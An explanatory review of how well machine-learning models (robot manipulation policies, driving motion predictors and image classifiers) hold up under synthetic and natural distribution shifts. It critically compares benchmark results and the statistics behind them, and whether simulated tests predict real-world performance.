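LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and many policies now complete over 90% of its episodes. Two earlier benchmarks tested whether policies keep these scores when conditions change. According to Xie and colleagues, *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) varies the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings, and *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) also varies camera viewpoints, lighting, textures and sensor noise.

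*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) adds changes that happen while the robot is working. A tester sets its 22 static shifts before the episode, while its 20 runtime shifts begin after the robot has started to move. For example, someone might move the basket before the robot starts, or while the robot is carrying a can of soup towards it. The paper opens with examples of policies that carried out their usual grasp after the object had gone, and that moved almost identically when the instruction was meaningless. It adds that these examples alone do not prove memorisation.

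The benchmark tested 17 policies on eight tasks. The static shifts lowered their success rates by an average of 32 percentage points, and the runtime shifts lowered them by an average of 26.5. The two policies designed for robustness, Anchor-Align and RIPT-VLA, lost 35 and 33 points under static shifts, slightly more than the average policy.

Some static shifts have a runtime counterpart, which allows a fairer comparison. The policy LingBot-VA succeeded in 57% of episodes when the object's target location had moved beforehand, and in 29% when it moved during the episode. Camera changes showed the reverse pattern, with 6% success when the camera changed beforehand and 61% when it changed during the episode. This may be because the policy has already seen familiar images for the first part of the task when the camera changes late, while a late change of target disrupts a movement already under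 way. In both cases, a static test alone would give a poor estimate of performance when conditions change during the task.

Pausing after a runtime shift raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of the five policies the researchers tried it on, bringing it close to the unshifted rate. The fifth, OpenVLA-OFT, lost 16 points. Replaying a recording of a successful, undisturbed episode made all five worse on average, as one would expect if objects are no longer where they were in the recording.

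One static shift affecting how the robot executes its actions left 15 of the 17 policies with a success rate of 5% or less. Most of the tasks were still possible under this shift, since X-VLA succeeded in 72% of episodes and LingBot-VA in 87%.

It is unclear whether the tasks remained possible when shifts were combined. Five policies that coped well with certain shifts separately fell to between 9% and 13% when two or three of those shifts occurred together. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents this as a failure to combine separate kinds of robustness. However, the test has eight tasks and all five scores are close to one in eight, so the scores would look the same if the combined shifts had made seven tasks impossible and left the eighth unaffected. People reviewed 1,648 shifted tasks for feasibility over six rounds, but that number is consistent with 40 tasks with up to 42 single shifts each, so it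 probably doesn't include the combinations. Scores for each task, or one successful demonstration by a person, would settle whether the combined shifts made tasks impossible.

Training on examples of the shifts helped with some more than others. The researchers trained the policy π0.5 further on five kinds of shift, using ten recorded episodes for each of eight training tasks, and then tested it on other tasks. Its success rate rose from 20% to 96% with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8% to 21% with camera changes. The skill of going around an obstacle may transfer easily between tasks. A new camera angle changes how every position in the image maps to the room, and the policy apparently learned little about this mapping from so few examples.

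### A two-armed robot and a mouse battery

Chen and colleagues included π0.5, a vision-language-action policy, in their benchmark of robust control methods. They trained it on recordings of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then varied eight factors separately in simulation. The three physical factors had three levels each, and the other five had four. For command delay and command noise, level 2 matched what the researchers had measured on the real robot, so level 1 was milder than real conditions and levels 3 and 4 were more severe.

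At the strongest level, the policy kept 95% of its normal performance under altered gravity but only 33% under blur. The amount of change in the images was a poor predictor of how much performance fell. By the researchers' measure, the strongest blur altered the images by 13%, while the strongest brightness change altered them about seven times as much but barely reduced performance. Blur removes the fine edges that a robot needs to line up a battery with its slot, but changing the brightness preserves most of them.

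These percentages measure how closely the robot's joints follow the recorded demonstration, not how often the robot succeeds. A robot that inserted the battery by a different route would lose points, while one that followed the recording closely but missed the slot by a millimetre would lose almost none. The robot may therefore have scored 95% under altered gravity despite failures in the last step of the task.

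### Quality and stability in driving

*CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tests the models that self-driving cars use to predict where nearby vehicles and pedestrians will go. It uses only recorded traffic scenes, about 45,000 from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and divides them in three ways, each time keeping one unusual kind of scene out of training.

One division held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users, and deleted those road users from the test scenes. Another held out the 15% with the highest risk scores, and the last held out the road layouts that differed most clearly from the rest. For comparison, the researchers also trained every model on a random division. Dividing existing scenes gives less control over the shift than generating them. For example, risky scenes may also have denser traffic.

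They report two scores for each model. Both start from a ratio of errors:

ratio = error of the reference / error of the model

The reference for quality is a naive predictor that uses only the past path of the vehicle it predicts, without a map or other traffic, and the reference for stability is the same model trained and tested on the random division. The researchers calculate the ratio on familiar scenes and on held-out ones, take the square root of the two ratios' product, and average the result over five measures of error. A score above 1 means the model did better than its reference.

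The need for both scores is clear from one measure, the distance in metres between the predicted and the actual final position (taking the best of six predictions). These are the errors in the division by irrelevant road users:

| Predictor | Random division, test scenes | Shifted division, held-out scenes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 10.69 | 12.76 | 19% |
| Wayformer | 2.33 | 2.94 | 27% |

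Wayformer, a large model that uses the map and the surrounding traffic, lost slightly more accuracy in relative terms than the naive predictor, with a stability of 0.87 against 0.88. But its predictions in the shifted scenes were still more than four times as accurate as the naive predictor's. The naive predictor had little accuracy to lose because it never used the information that the shift disturbed.

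Averaging the published scores over the three shifts gives the following:

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |

The naive predictor ranks last on quality but first on stability. It ranks first only because of the road layouts, where it scored 1.19, compared with 0.95 on each of the other two shifts. The held-out roads are mostly long and straight, so a predictor that knows only a vehicle's past path does well on them. Stability therefore also depends on whether the held-out scenes are easier, and a high score can't be taken as robustness without checking this.

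Quality can also obscure specific failures because it averages over different kinds of error. In the held-out risky scenes, Wayformer's predicted paths collided with other road users 6.6% of the time, against 5.3% for the naive predictor, even though Wayformer's predicted positions were far more accurate. Navarro and colleagues attribute all differences to the shift, but they trained each model only once per division, so a second training run could have changed the closer scores, such as the 0.97 and 0.99 for stability.

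For robots, too, it is useful to compare both the size of the drop and the final score. Under the static shifts in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the policy π0 had the smallest drop of the 17 policies, falling 25 percentage points from 64% to 39%. MolmoAct2 fell 26 points but still scored 71%.

### Which changes do most harm

Blur was the most harmful factor in both the kitchen test and the battery test. This agreement is fairly strong evidence because the two tests used different policies, tasks and scoring. Brightness mattered little in either test, and the world models with pretrained features were also robust to lighting changes on the cube task. By contrast, the lightness step in the Fashion-MNIST series reduced the performance of the anomaly detector Reverse Distillation about as much as the hue step did.

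Changing the camera angle often makes models fail, but the size of the turn needed differs between studies. Turns of up to 6° lowered GR00T N1.5's success, and 5° was enough to bring LeWM close to random behaviour. In one group of LIBERO tasks, at least ten of the 17 policies succeeded in under 2% of episodes after a camera change. A 5° turn barely affected the two world models with pretrained features. Pretraining alone can't explain their tolerance, since most of the policies that failed on LIBERO had also learned from large datasets. The cube task's high floor may have hidden part of the loss.

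Changing the background colour hurt all three kinds of model in PushT, but on the cube task a new floor colour barely affected the two with pretrained features. Testing on only one of these tasks would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

The results differ most for physics. Altered gravity did almost no harm in the battery test, whereas altered physics did more damage than any other shift in the Hopper and Pusher simulations from the same benchmark. Those simulations varied several physical properties together and scored reward, while the battery test changed only gravity and scored how closely the robot matched a recording.

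## Whether results under synthetic shifts predict results under real ones

Most of the tests described so far used generated or artificially altered scenes. A team that wants to deploy a model needs to know whether the results also hold on data from its own cameras, customers or patients. Whether they do depends partly on what the generated scenes leave out.

### What a generator leaves out

A generator can change only the factors its builders chose. *DiagViB-6* has six, and raindrops on the lens are not among them, so a model could pass every test made with it and still fail when it rains.

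Real factors also tend to change together. At dusk, a street gets darker, its colours shift, and its shadows lengthen and fade. A generator with separate controls for brightness, colour and shadow can imitate this, but only if somebody knows which values occur together. Testing every combination doesn't solve the problem. With five levels per factor there are 125 combinations, and only five of them might occur at dusk. A model could fail on all five and lose at most 4 percentage points from its average score.

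A natural shift can also come from collecting new examples of the same things, as ImageNet-V2 did when it repeated ImageNet with new photographs. People label both sets about equally well, but all 78 standard classifiers that Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* were less accurate on the new set. Someone building a synthetic image generator wouldn't know which factor to change to reproduce that drop in accuracy.

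Labels can change too, as they did when the annotator changed in the brain-scan study by Gordaliza and colleagues. A generator that keeps every label fixed can't reveal this problem.

Carvalho and colleagues point out that staining differences among Camelyon17's tissue images, which come from five hospitals, are easy to see and could be simulated. But a new hospital's patients also differ in age and other illnesses. These differences can't be identified without further records, and the researchers consider them infeasible to simulate. They raise this as an objection to relying on data augmentation alone, and it applies equally to synthetic tests.

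It is unclear how much this omission matters for Camelyon17. Earlier research cited by Carvalho and colleagues found that staining is the main source of variation between the hospitals' images. If it is also the main reason that models do worse at a new hospital, a program that alters the stain could reproduce most of the real shift. A builder could check this by recolouring images from a familiar hospital to match those from a new one. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.87 on the original images, 0.80 on the recoloured ones and 0.77 at the new hospital. The simulated stain would reproduce 0.07 of the 0.10 loss. The other 0.03 could come from the scanner, the patients or imperfect recolouring.

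### Effective robustness

In the best-known comparison of synthetic and natural shifts, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The synthetic shifts included 38 corruptions, such as noise and blur, as well as adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to mislead a network. The seven natural shifts included ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet (photographs of objects in a variety of scenes) and sets of neighbouring video frames.

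More accurate classifiers usually do better under a shift as well, so a high score on shifted images may only reflect high accuracy in general. The researchers therefore defined effective robustness, which measures how far a classifier exceeds the score that its ordinary accuracy predicts:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of a standard classifier with the same acc₁. To estimate β, the researchers fitted a line to the standard classifiers' results after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%. The line fitted very closely for ImageNet-V2 (r² = 1.00) and ObjectNet (r² = 0.95).

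Suppose standard classifiers with an ordinary accuracy of 0.80 usually reach 0.70 on a shifted set, and those with 0.90 usually reach 0.80. A classifier that goes from 0.80 to 0.75 has an effective robustness of 0.05. One that goes from 0.90 to 0.76 has an effective robustness of −0.04, although it is slightly more accurate than the first classifier on the shifted set.

A method can raise effective robustness and still make a classifier less accurate. Networks trained to resist adversarial attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 percentage points on one set of video frames. But on the hardest frames, ResNet-50 networks with this training were on average 8.5 points less accurate than a ResNet-50 without it. Taori and colleagues call this difference in accuracy relative robustness, and they consider a method useful only if it improves both relative and effective robustness.

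The study found little transfer from synthetic to natural shifts. Among classifiers with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. No single synthetic measure consistently predicted robustness to the natural shifts, although some were much better than others. Scores under changed brightness or Gaussian blur, for example, were more closely related to scores on newly collected data sets. But training on brightness changes or blur did not give classifiers substantial effective robustness on those data sets, so the relationship is probably not causal.

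The correlation of 0.24 may be low partly because the classifiers varied so little in effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Among the more accurate classifiers, the largest value the researchers name is 2.1 points. When all the classifiers lie so close to the line, small random differences can hide a real relationship. The correlation is therefore stronger evidence about ImageNet-V2 than about natural shifts that separate classifiers more widely.

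### Gains that carry over

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) reached the more favourable conclusion that some gains on artificial tests carry over to real changes in texture and local image statistics, but not to changes of geography. They also introduced ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and DeepAugment, which alters training images.

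Taori and colleagues confirmed that DeepAugment helps on ImageNet-R. Combined with AugMix, another augmentation method, it gave a classifier an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points, although resistance to adversarial attacks had not predicted robustness on ImageNet-V2.

The two studies are compatible because natural shifts differ from one another. A painting of a fox has brush strokes instead of fur, so a network that has learned to rely less on fine texture has an advantage. Relying less on texture helps little on ImageNet-V2, which contains ordinary photographs. A cooking stove from another country may have an unfamiliar shape, which a network would not learn from added noise or altered texture. Taori and colleagues also averaged many corruptions into one score, which can hide a useful relationship between one synthetic change and one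 natural shift.

Results under a synthetic shift probably best predict results under a real one when both shifts change the same visual features. Similarly, data augmentation helps most with corruptions that resemble the augmentations.

More training data helped on several natural shifts, but unevenly. On ImageNet-R, one classifier trained with extra data had an effective robustness of 29.1 points. On ImageNet-V2, EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on 300 million additional images, still lost 7.5 points of accuracy, compared with an expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection showed no improvement.

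### Tests on current vision models

These two studies are now dated, and most of their classifiers were trained only on ImageNet. The master's thesis *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (Leinberger, 2026) compares rendered and natural tests for newer models, including CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. It uses two sets of images of everyday objects, rendered with a game engine. The Multi-Factor set varies the viewpoint, material, lighting, background and fog. The Multi-Color set renders the objects in plain plastic of different colours.

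The table gives rank correlations between the models' accuracies on the rendered sets and on sets of photographs or other real pictures. A value of 1 means the models rank in the same order on both sets, 0 means the two rankings are unrelated, and −1 means the order is reversed. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an older ResNet-50 misclassified.

| Compared with | Multi-Factor | Multi-Color |
|---|---|---|
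| ObjectNet | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.69 |

These correlations are much stronger than those from 2020, but they measure something easier to predict. Leinberger ranked the models by raw accuracy, without subtracting what their ordinary accuracy predicts. The models ranged from a small, early version of DINO, which recognised 7% of the Multi-Factor images, to a large DINOv2, which recognised 39%. Almost any sensible test would rank the large DINOv2 above the small DINO. Several of the models are also versions of the same network with and without further training, so they are not independent.

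Results on the rendered sets agree more closely with results on ObjectNet than with those on ordinary ImageNet. This suggests that the rendered sets provide some information about difficult natural shifts that ImageNet accuracy does not. Calculating effective robustness on both the rendered and the natural sets would test this directly.

The medium-sized DINOv3 illustrates how much the choice of synthetic factors can matter. It recognised 27% of the Multi-Factor images, about as many as a comparable CLIP model, but only 8% of the Multi-Color ones. It also did badly on natural photographs, with 11% on ObjectNet and 9% on ImageNet-A, which the Multi-Factor result alone would not have predicted. However, the same model fell from 79% on ordinary ImageNet to 54% on ImageNet-V2, a far larger drop than other models had. An error in processing its images or features could explain all these low scores,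 so Leinberger's conclusion about the model needs independent replication.

The thesis's scores on ImageNet-C are even less reliable. The large DINOv3 scored 96% on these corrupted photographs and 83% on the clean originals, which is implausible. The likely cause is the classification method, which labels each image by finding the most similar images in a reference collection. When testing clean ImageNet photographs, Leinberger excluded each photograph from its own list of similar images, but did not do this for the other data sets, so a corrupted photograph could probably match its own clean original. This problem also makes the thesis's reported correlations between ImageNet-C and the rendered sets unusable.

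In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether synthetic changes can predict which individual photographs a model will get wrong. They tested 44 classifiers on photographs that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed, then rephotographed under many conditions. Rephotographing changes the image physically, so it is closer to real use than digital noise is.

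For each original photograph, Wei and colleagues made 18 corrupted copies, using nine corruptions at two severities. They averaged the probability that a classifier gave to the correct class across the copies. A low average marked the photograph as risky. They considered only photographs that the classifier had recognised in their original form, and counted how many of its failures on the recaptures came from the riskiest 20%. The results for mild recaptures were as follows:

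| How the riskiest 20% were chosen | Failures found, screen | Failures found, print |
|---|---|---|
| Response to 18 corruptions | 67% | 45% |
| Response to 18 changes of geometry or brightness | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the original photograph | 58% | 36% |
| At random | 20% | 20% |

The corruptions therefore help, but the classifier's confidence on the clean photograph already gives much of the same information without extra computation. The corruptions add information about the individual photograph, beyond how difficult its class is. When the researchers swapped the corruption scores among photographs of the same class, the AUROC for predicting failures fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 on the screen recaptures and from 0.80 to 0.58 on the prints.

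Under the harshest printing conditions, the method was barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.51. Even a perfect ranking could place only a small share of the failures under these conditions in the riskiest 20% of photographs. If 90% of the photographs fail, that share is at most 22%.

Wei and colleagues also tried to predict how whole models would perform. How much their method helped depended on what they predicted and which simpler method they compared it with. The results for single photographs come from one pool of 1,000 images, some of which the researchers had used when first exploring the method. They state that their checks included no independent replication by people, and people have yet to review the labels of the recaptures.

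Other recent results are mixed. Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ImageNet and their *CNS-Bench* images, which improved its accuracy on a shifted set of real photographs. But Jeon and colleagues found that the general-purpose models they tested did well on controlled data sets and often poorly on natural ones.

### Real photographs sorted by factor

A tester can also use real photographs and identify the factors afterwards. *OOD-CV* (2022) groups photographs of ten kinds of object by what is unusual about them, such as the object's pose, shape or texture, its surroundings or the weather. *ImageNet-X* (2022) adds human annotations of 16 factors, including pose, background and lighting, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The annotations showed that improving performance on one factor can reduce it on another. For example, strong random cropping during training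 made models worse at recognising small objects.

Sorted photographs avoid the artefacts of a generator, but they give less control. A photograph of a car in fog may also show a different model of car on a different road, so lower accuracy on foggy photographs has several possible causes, as with the new hospitals in Camelyon17. The number of photographs also limits the test, because there may be very few in which only the pose is unusual.

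The recaptures Wei and colleagues used offer more control, since the same photograph appears under 54 screen conditions or 162 print conditions. But the scene is flat and never changes, so the recaptures test changes in camera and lighting, but not new viewpoints or objects.

Sorted photographs are useful for checking a generator. A builder could test several models on both generated fog and real foggy photographs and compare the losses. If the same models lose the most in both tests, generated fog is a reasonable substitute for real fog, at least for ranking those models.

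### Five detectors on clothes and tissue

Carvalho and colleagues tested the same five anomaly detectors on the Fashion-MNIST series and on tissue from unseen hospitals. They did not compare the two rankings, so the comparison below comes from arithmetic on their tables. The hospital scores are averages over three unseen hospitals for detectors trained on two other hospitals without the invariance penalty. The Fashion-MNIST scores were measured after all four changes. Each loss is the difference from the detector's score under familiar conditions.

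| Detector | AUROC, unseen hospitals | AUROC, four synthetic changes | Loss, hospitals | Loss, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STFPM | 0.771 | 0.516 | 0.096 | 0.236 |
| Reverse Distillation | 0.745 | 0.543 | 0.123 | 0.194 |
| MeanShift | 0.712 | 0.643 | 0.044 | 0.108 |
| Red PANDA | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.108 | 0.115 |
| CSI | 0.535 | 0.542 | 0.066 | 0.149 |

STFPM is the best detector on tissue images from unseen hospitals and the worst on synthetically shifted images of clothes. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.3, so picking a detector by its score on the clothes images would have been a poor way to pick one for tissue.

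Five detectors are too few for this correlation to prove anything. Two random rankings of five items would have a correlation of −0.3 or lower about a third of the time. The scores of Reverse Distillation and CSI on the clothes differ by only 0.001, and swapping their ranks would change the correlation to −0.6. The correlation is −0.1 for detectors trained on data from three hospitals and tested on data from the other two.

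The two tests differ in more than the type of shift. One task is to tell two kinds of clothing apart and the other is to find tumours. The researchers also tuned the detectors separately for each data set. Even under familiar conditions, the two rankings have a correlation of only 0.5.

The losses agree better across the two tests than the scores do. Their rank correlation is 0.5, and MeanShift has the smallest loss in both tests. This evidence is statistically just as weak, but it suggests that a synthetic test might help identify a stable detector even if it can't identify the most accurate one. A study of whether synthetic tests predict real performance therefore needs to specify whether it is predicting the score or the loss.

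In the same tables, the invariance penalty raised all five detectors' average scores, both on the shifted clothes and at the unseen hospitals. However, the size of a detector's gain on the clothes barely predicted its gain at the hospitals (the rank correlation is 0.1). Red PANDA, for example, gained the most at the hospitals, 0.083, but only 0.028 on the clothes.

In Carvalho and colleagues' results, the penalty's average gain is 0.053 at the hospitals and 0.039 after the four synthetic changes. These figures don't support their claim that the penalty works better when someone has changed the style factors directly than when the environments are less clearly separated, as with hospitals. The figures don't establish the opposite either, because different penalty weights and floor effects could explain the difference.

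Other methods for learning stable features have not transferred as well. Invariant risk minimisation, which Carvalho and colleagues mention, looks for features that predict the label equally well in every training environment. Koh and colleagues found that it tends to perform poorly on the natural shifts in *WILDS*.

### Simulated and physical robot tests

Robotics researchers can compare simulation with reality more directly by running the same policy in both, and recent comparisons have found high agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physical scenes of RoboArena, a leaderboard based on real robots, with a neural network that generates what the robot's cameras would see. Across eight policies, the simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989 and a rank correlation of 0.970. Repeating the benchmark for all eight took the equivalent of only 100 hours on one H100 graphics processor.

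*WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real success rates for four policies on three tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong positive correlations on four tasks, though scores were slightly higher in the simulator. The people who built each simulator also measured the agreement, so none of these results is an independent check.

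*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) uses three measures of agreement between simulated and real scores. Pearson correlation, the kind given first for *RoboWorld*, measures how closely the scores fit a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the policies. Mean maximum rank violation also takes into account the size of ranking mistakes. For each policy, it finds the largest real difference in success between that policy and any other that the simulation puts in the wrong order with it, then averages these differences over all the policies.

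Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 78% and 40% of real episodes. If the simulator swaps the ranks of the first two, the mean maximum rank violation is (0.02 + 0.02 + 0)/3, or about 0.01. If it swaps the last two, the violation is (0 + 0.38 + 0.38)/3, or about 0.25. The Spearman correlation is 0.5 in both cases, but only the second mistake would lead a team to prefer a much worse policy.

None of the three measures detects a constant error. If every policy scores 20 percentage points higher in the simulator than in reality, all three measures would still show perfect agreement. A team that needs a success rate of at least 90% could then approve a robot that reaches 95% in the simulator but only 75% in reality.

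The match also has to include the shift the team cares about. *RoboWorld* used the same starting conditions as the real episodes, and the tests with *Interactive World Simulator* drew theirs from the simulator's training distribution. These results support using the simulators to rank policies under the conditions they were built to imitate, but they don't show that dimming the simulated lamps lowers success by as much as dimming the real ones.

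*WorldComposer* comes closer, because its comparison includes several levels of difficulty for generalisation. But combining levels can raise a correlation by itself, as this invented example shows:

| Policy | Simulated success, easy / medium / hard | Real success, easy / medium / hard |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90% / 60% / 30% | 80% / 50% / 20% |
| Q | 80% / 50% / 20% | 90% / 60% / 30% |

The correlation over these six pairs of scores is 0.92, yet at every level the policy that scores higher in simulation scores lower in the real tests. The correlation is high only because hard conditions lower scores in both settings. *WorldComposer* reports that its simulation also kept the order of the policies, which matters more for choosing between them. A test of graded shifts should include the correlation at each level and the correlation between simulated and real losses.

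Agreement is harder to achieve for single episodes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) warns that a real run and a simulated run from the same starting position may agree poorly, depending on the task, the policy and the condition that varies. For example, a gripper that barely holds an object in the simulator may drop it in reality. The researchers therefore average the results of 20 simulated episodes with starting positions inside a 2 cm by 2 cm square. They also use the same random seed in both settings.

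Some simulated scenes are hard to check against reality. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) builds its scenes from existing robot videos, so a full check would require rebuilding the same objects, textures and camera positions in a laboratory. The paper does this for one task, putting a carrot on a plate, with three policies. Two succeeded in both the simulator and reality, and the third repeatedly failed to grasp the carrot in both. That agreement is encouraging, but a simulator could achieve it just by separating two good policies from one that cannot do the task.

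### Whether failing a synthetic test matters

The *DiagViB-6* paper concedes that its tests are not enough to prove that a model will generalise to real data. It defends them as necessary for diagnosing how models rely on shortcuts, because researchers can rarely control the factors in real data this way. It also makes the stronger claim that all good vision models should resist shortcuts in all six of its factors.

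The first claim is convincing, although sorted photographs can now serve part of the same purpose. The stronger claim also has some appeal, because anyone who knows the shape of a 7 can easily read a blue one, so a model that can't has probably learned something other than the shape. But whether this failure matters in practice depends on several conditions.

A failure under a synthetic shift matters in practice only if the model meets that shift in use. A sorting machine in a closed box may always have the same lamp, camera and conveyor belt. If its model fails when the hue turns by 60°, but the lamp never changes the hue by more than 5°, the failure has no practical effect. The failure also doesn't matter if another part of the system removes the shift first. Many cameras correct colour balance automatically, so a model that cannot handle yellowish light may never receive a yellowish image.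 Testing the whole system, including the camera's software, would show whether the correction is sufficient.

The shifted factor also has to be irrelevant to the label. If a tester turns rust blue, a rust detector isn't wrong to stop reporting it.

Models sometimes fail on synthetic benchmarks because of how the images were generated rather than because of the shift being tested. In Leinberger's thesis, the accuracy of the large DINOv2 fell from 81% on ordinary photographs to 39% on the Multi-Factor images. Unusual materials and viewpoints account for some of that loss, but the rendering itself may also contribute. A tester should therefore first check that the model does well on unshifted rendered images. If it doesn't, its failure on shifted ones is poor evidence of how it would handle real changes in material or light.

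The effect on overall accuracy also depends on how common the change is. Suppose a new type of lamp affects 2% of a company's photographs, and accuracy on them falls from 95% to 45%. Overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point. But if all those photographs come from one factory, the model is wrong more than half the time there. An average over all users can hide a severe failure that affects only a few of them.

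STFPM failed on recoloured clothes but was the best of the five detectors at new hospitals. This doesn't disprove the stronger claim, because the results came from two different trained networks. Nobody tested the clothes network on tissue, or the tissue network on artificial changes of hue. The example shows that a failure on one task shouldn't rule out a whole training method, but not that a particular trained model can fail a synthetic shift and then cope with the same change in reality.

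For a particular trained model, the claim holds under narrower conditions. If the generator imitates a change accurately, the correct label stays the same, and the change occurs in the images the model receives in use, then a model that fails the test will also fail on those images. A team can often check these conditions with a small physical test. If a model fails when the simulated light turns yellow, the team can put a yellowish lamp over the conveyor belt and take a hundred photographs. Wei and colleagues' results suggest photographing the objects whose images the model handles worst under artificial corruptions, since these are likely to fail first.
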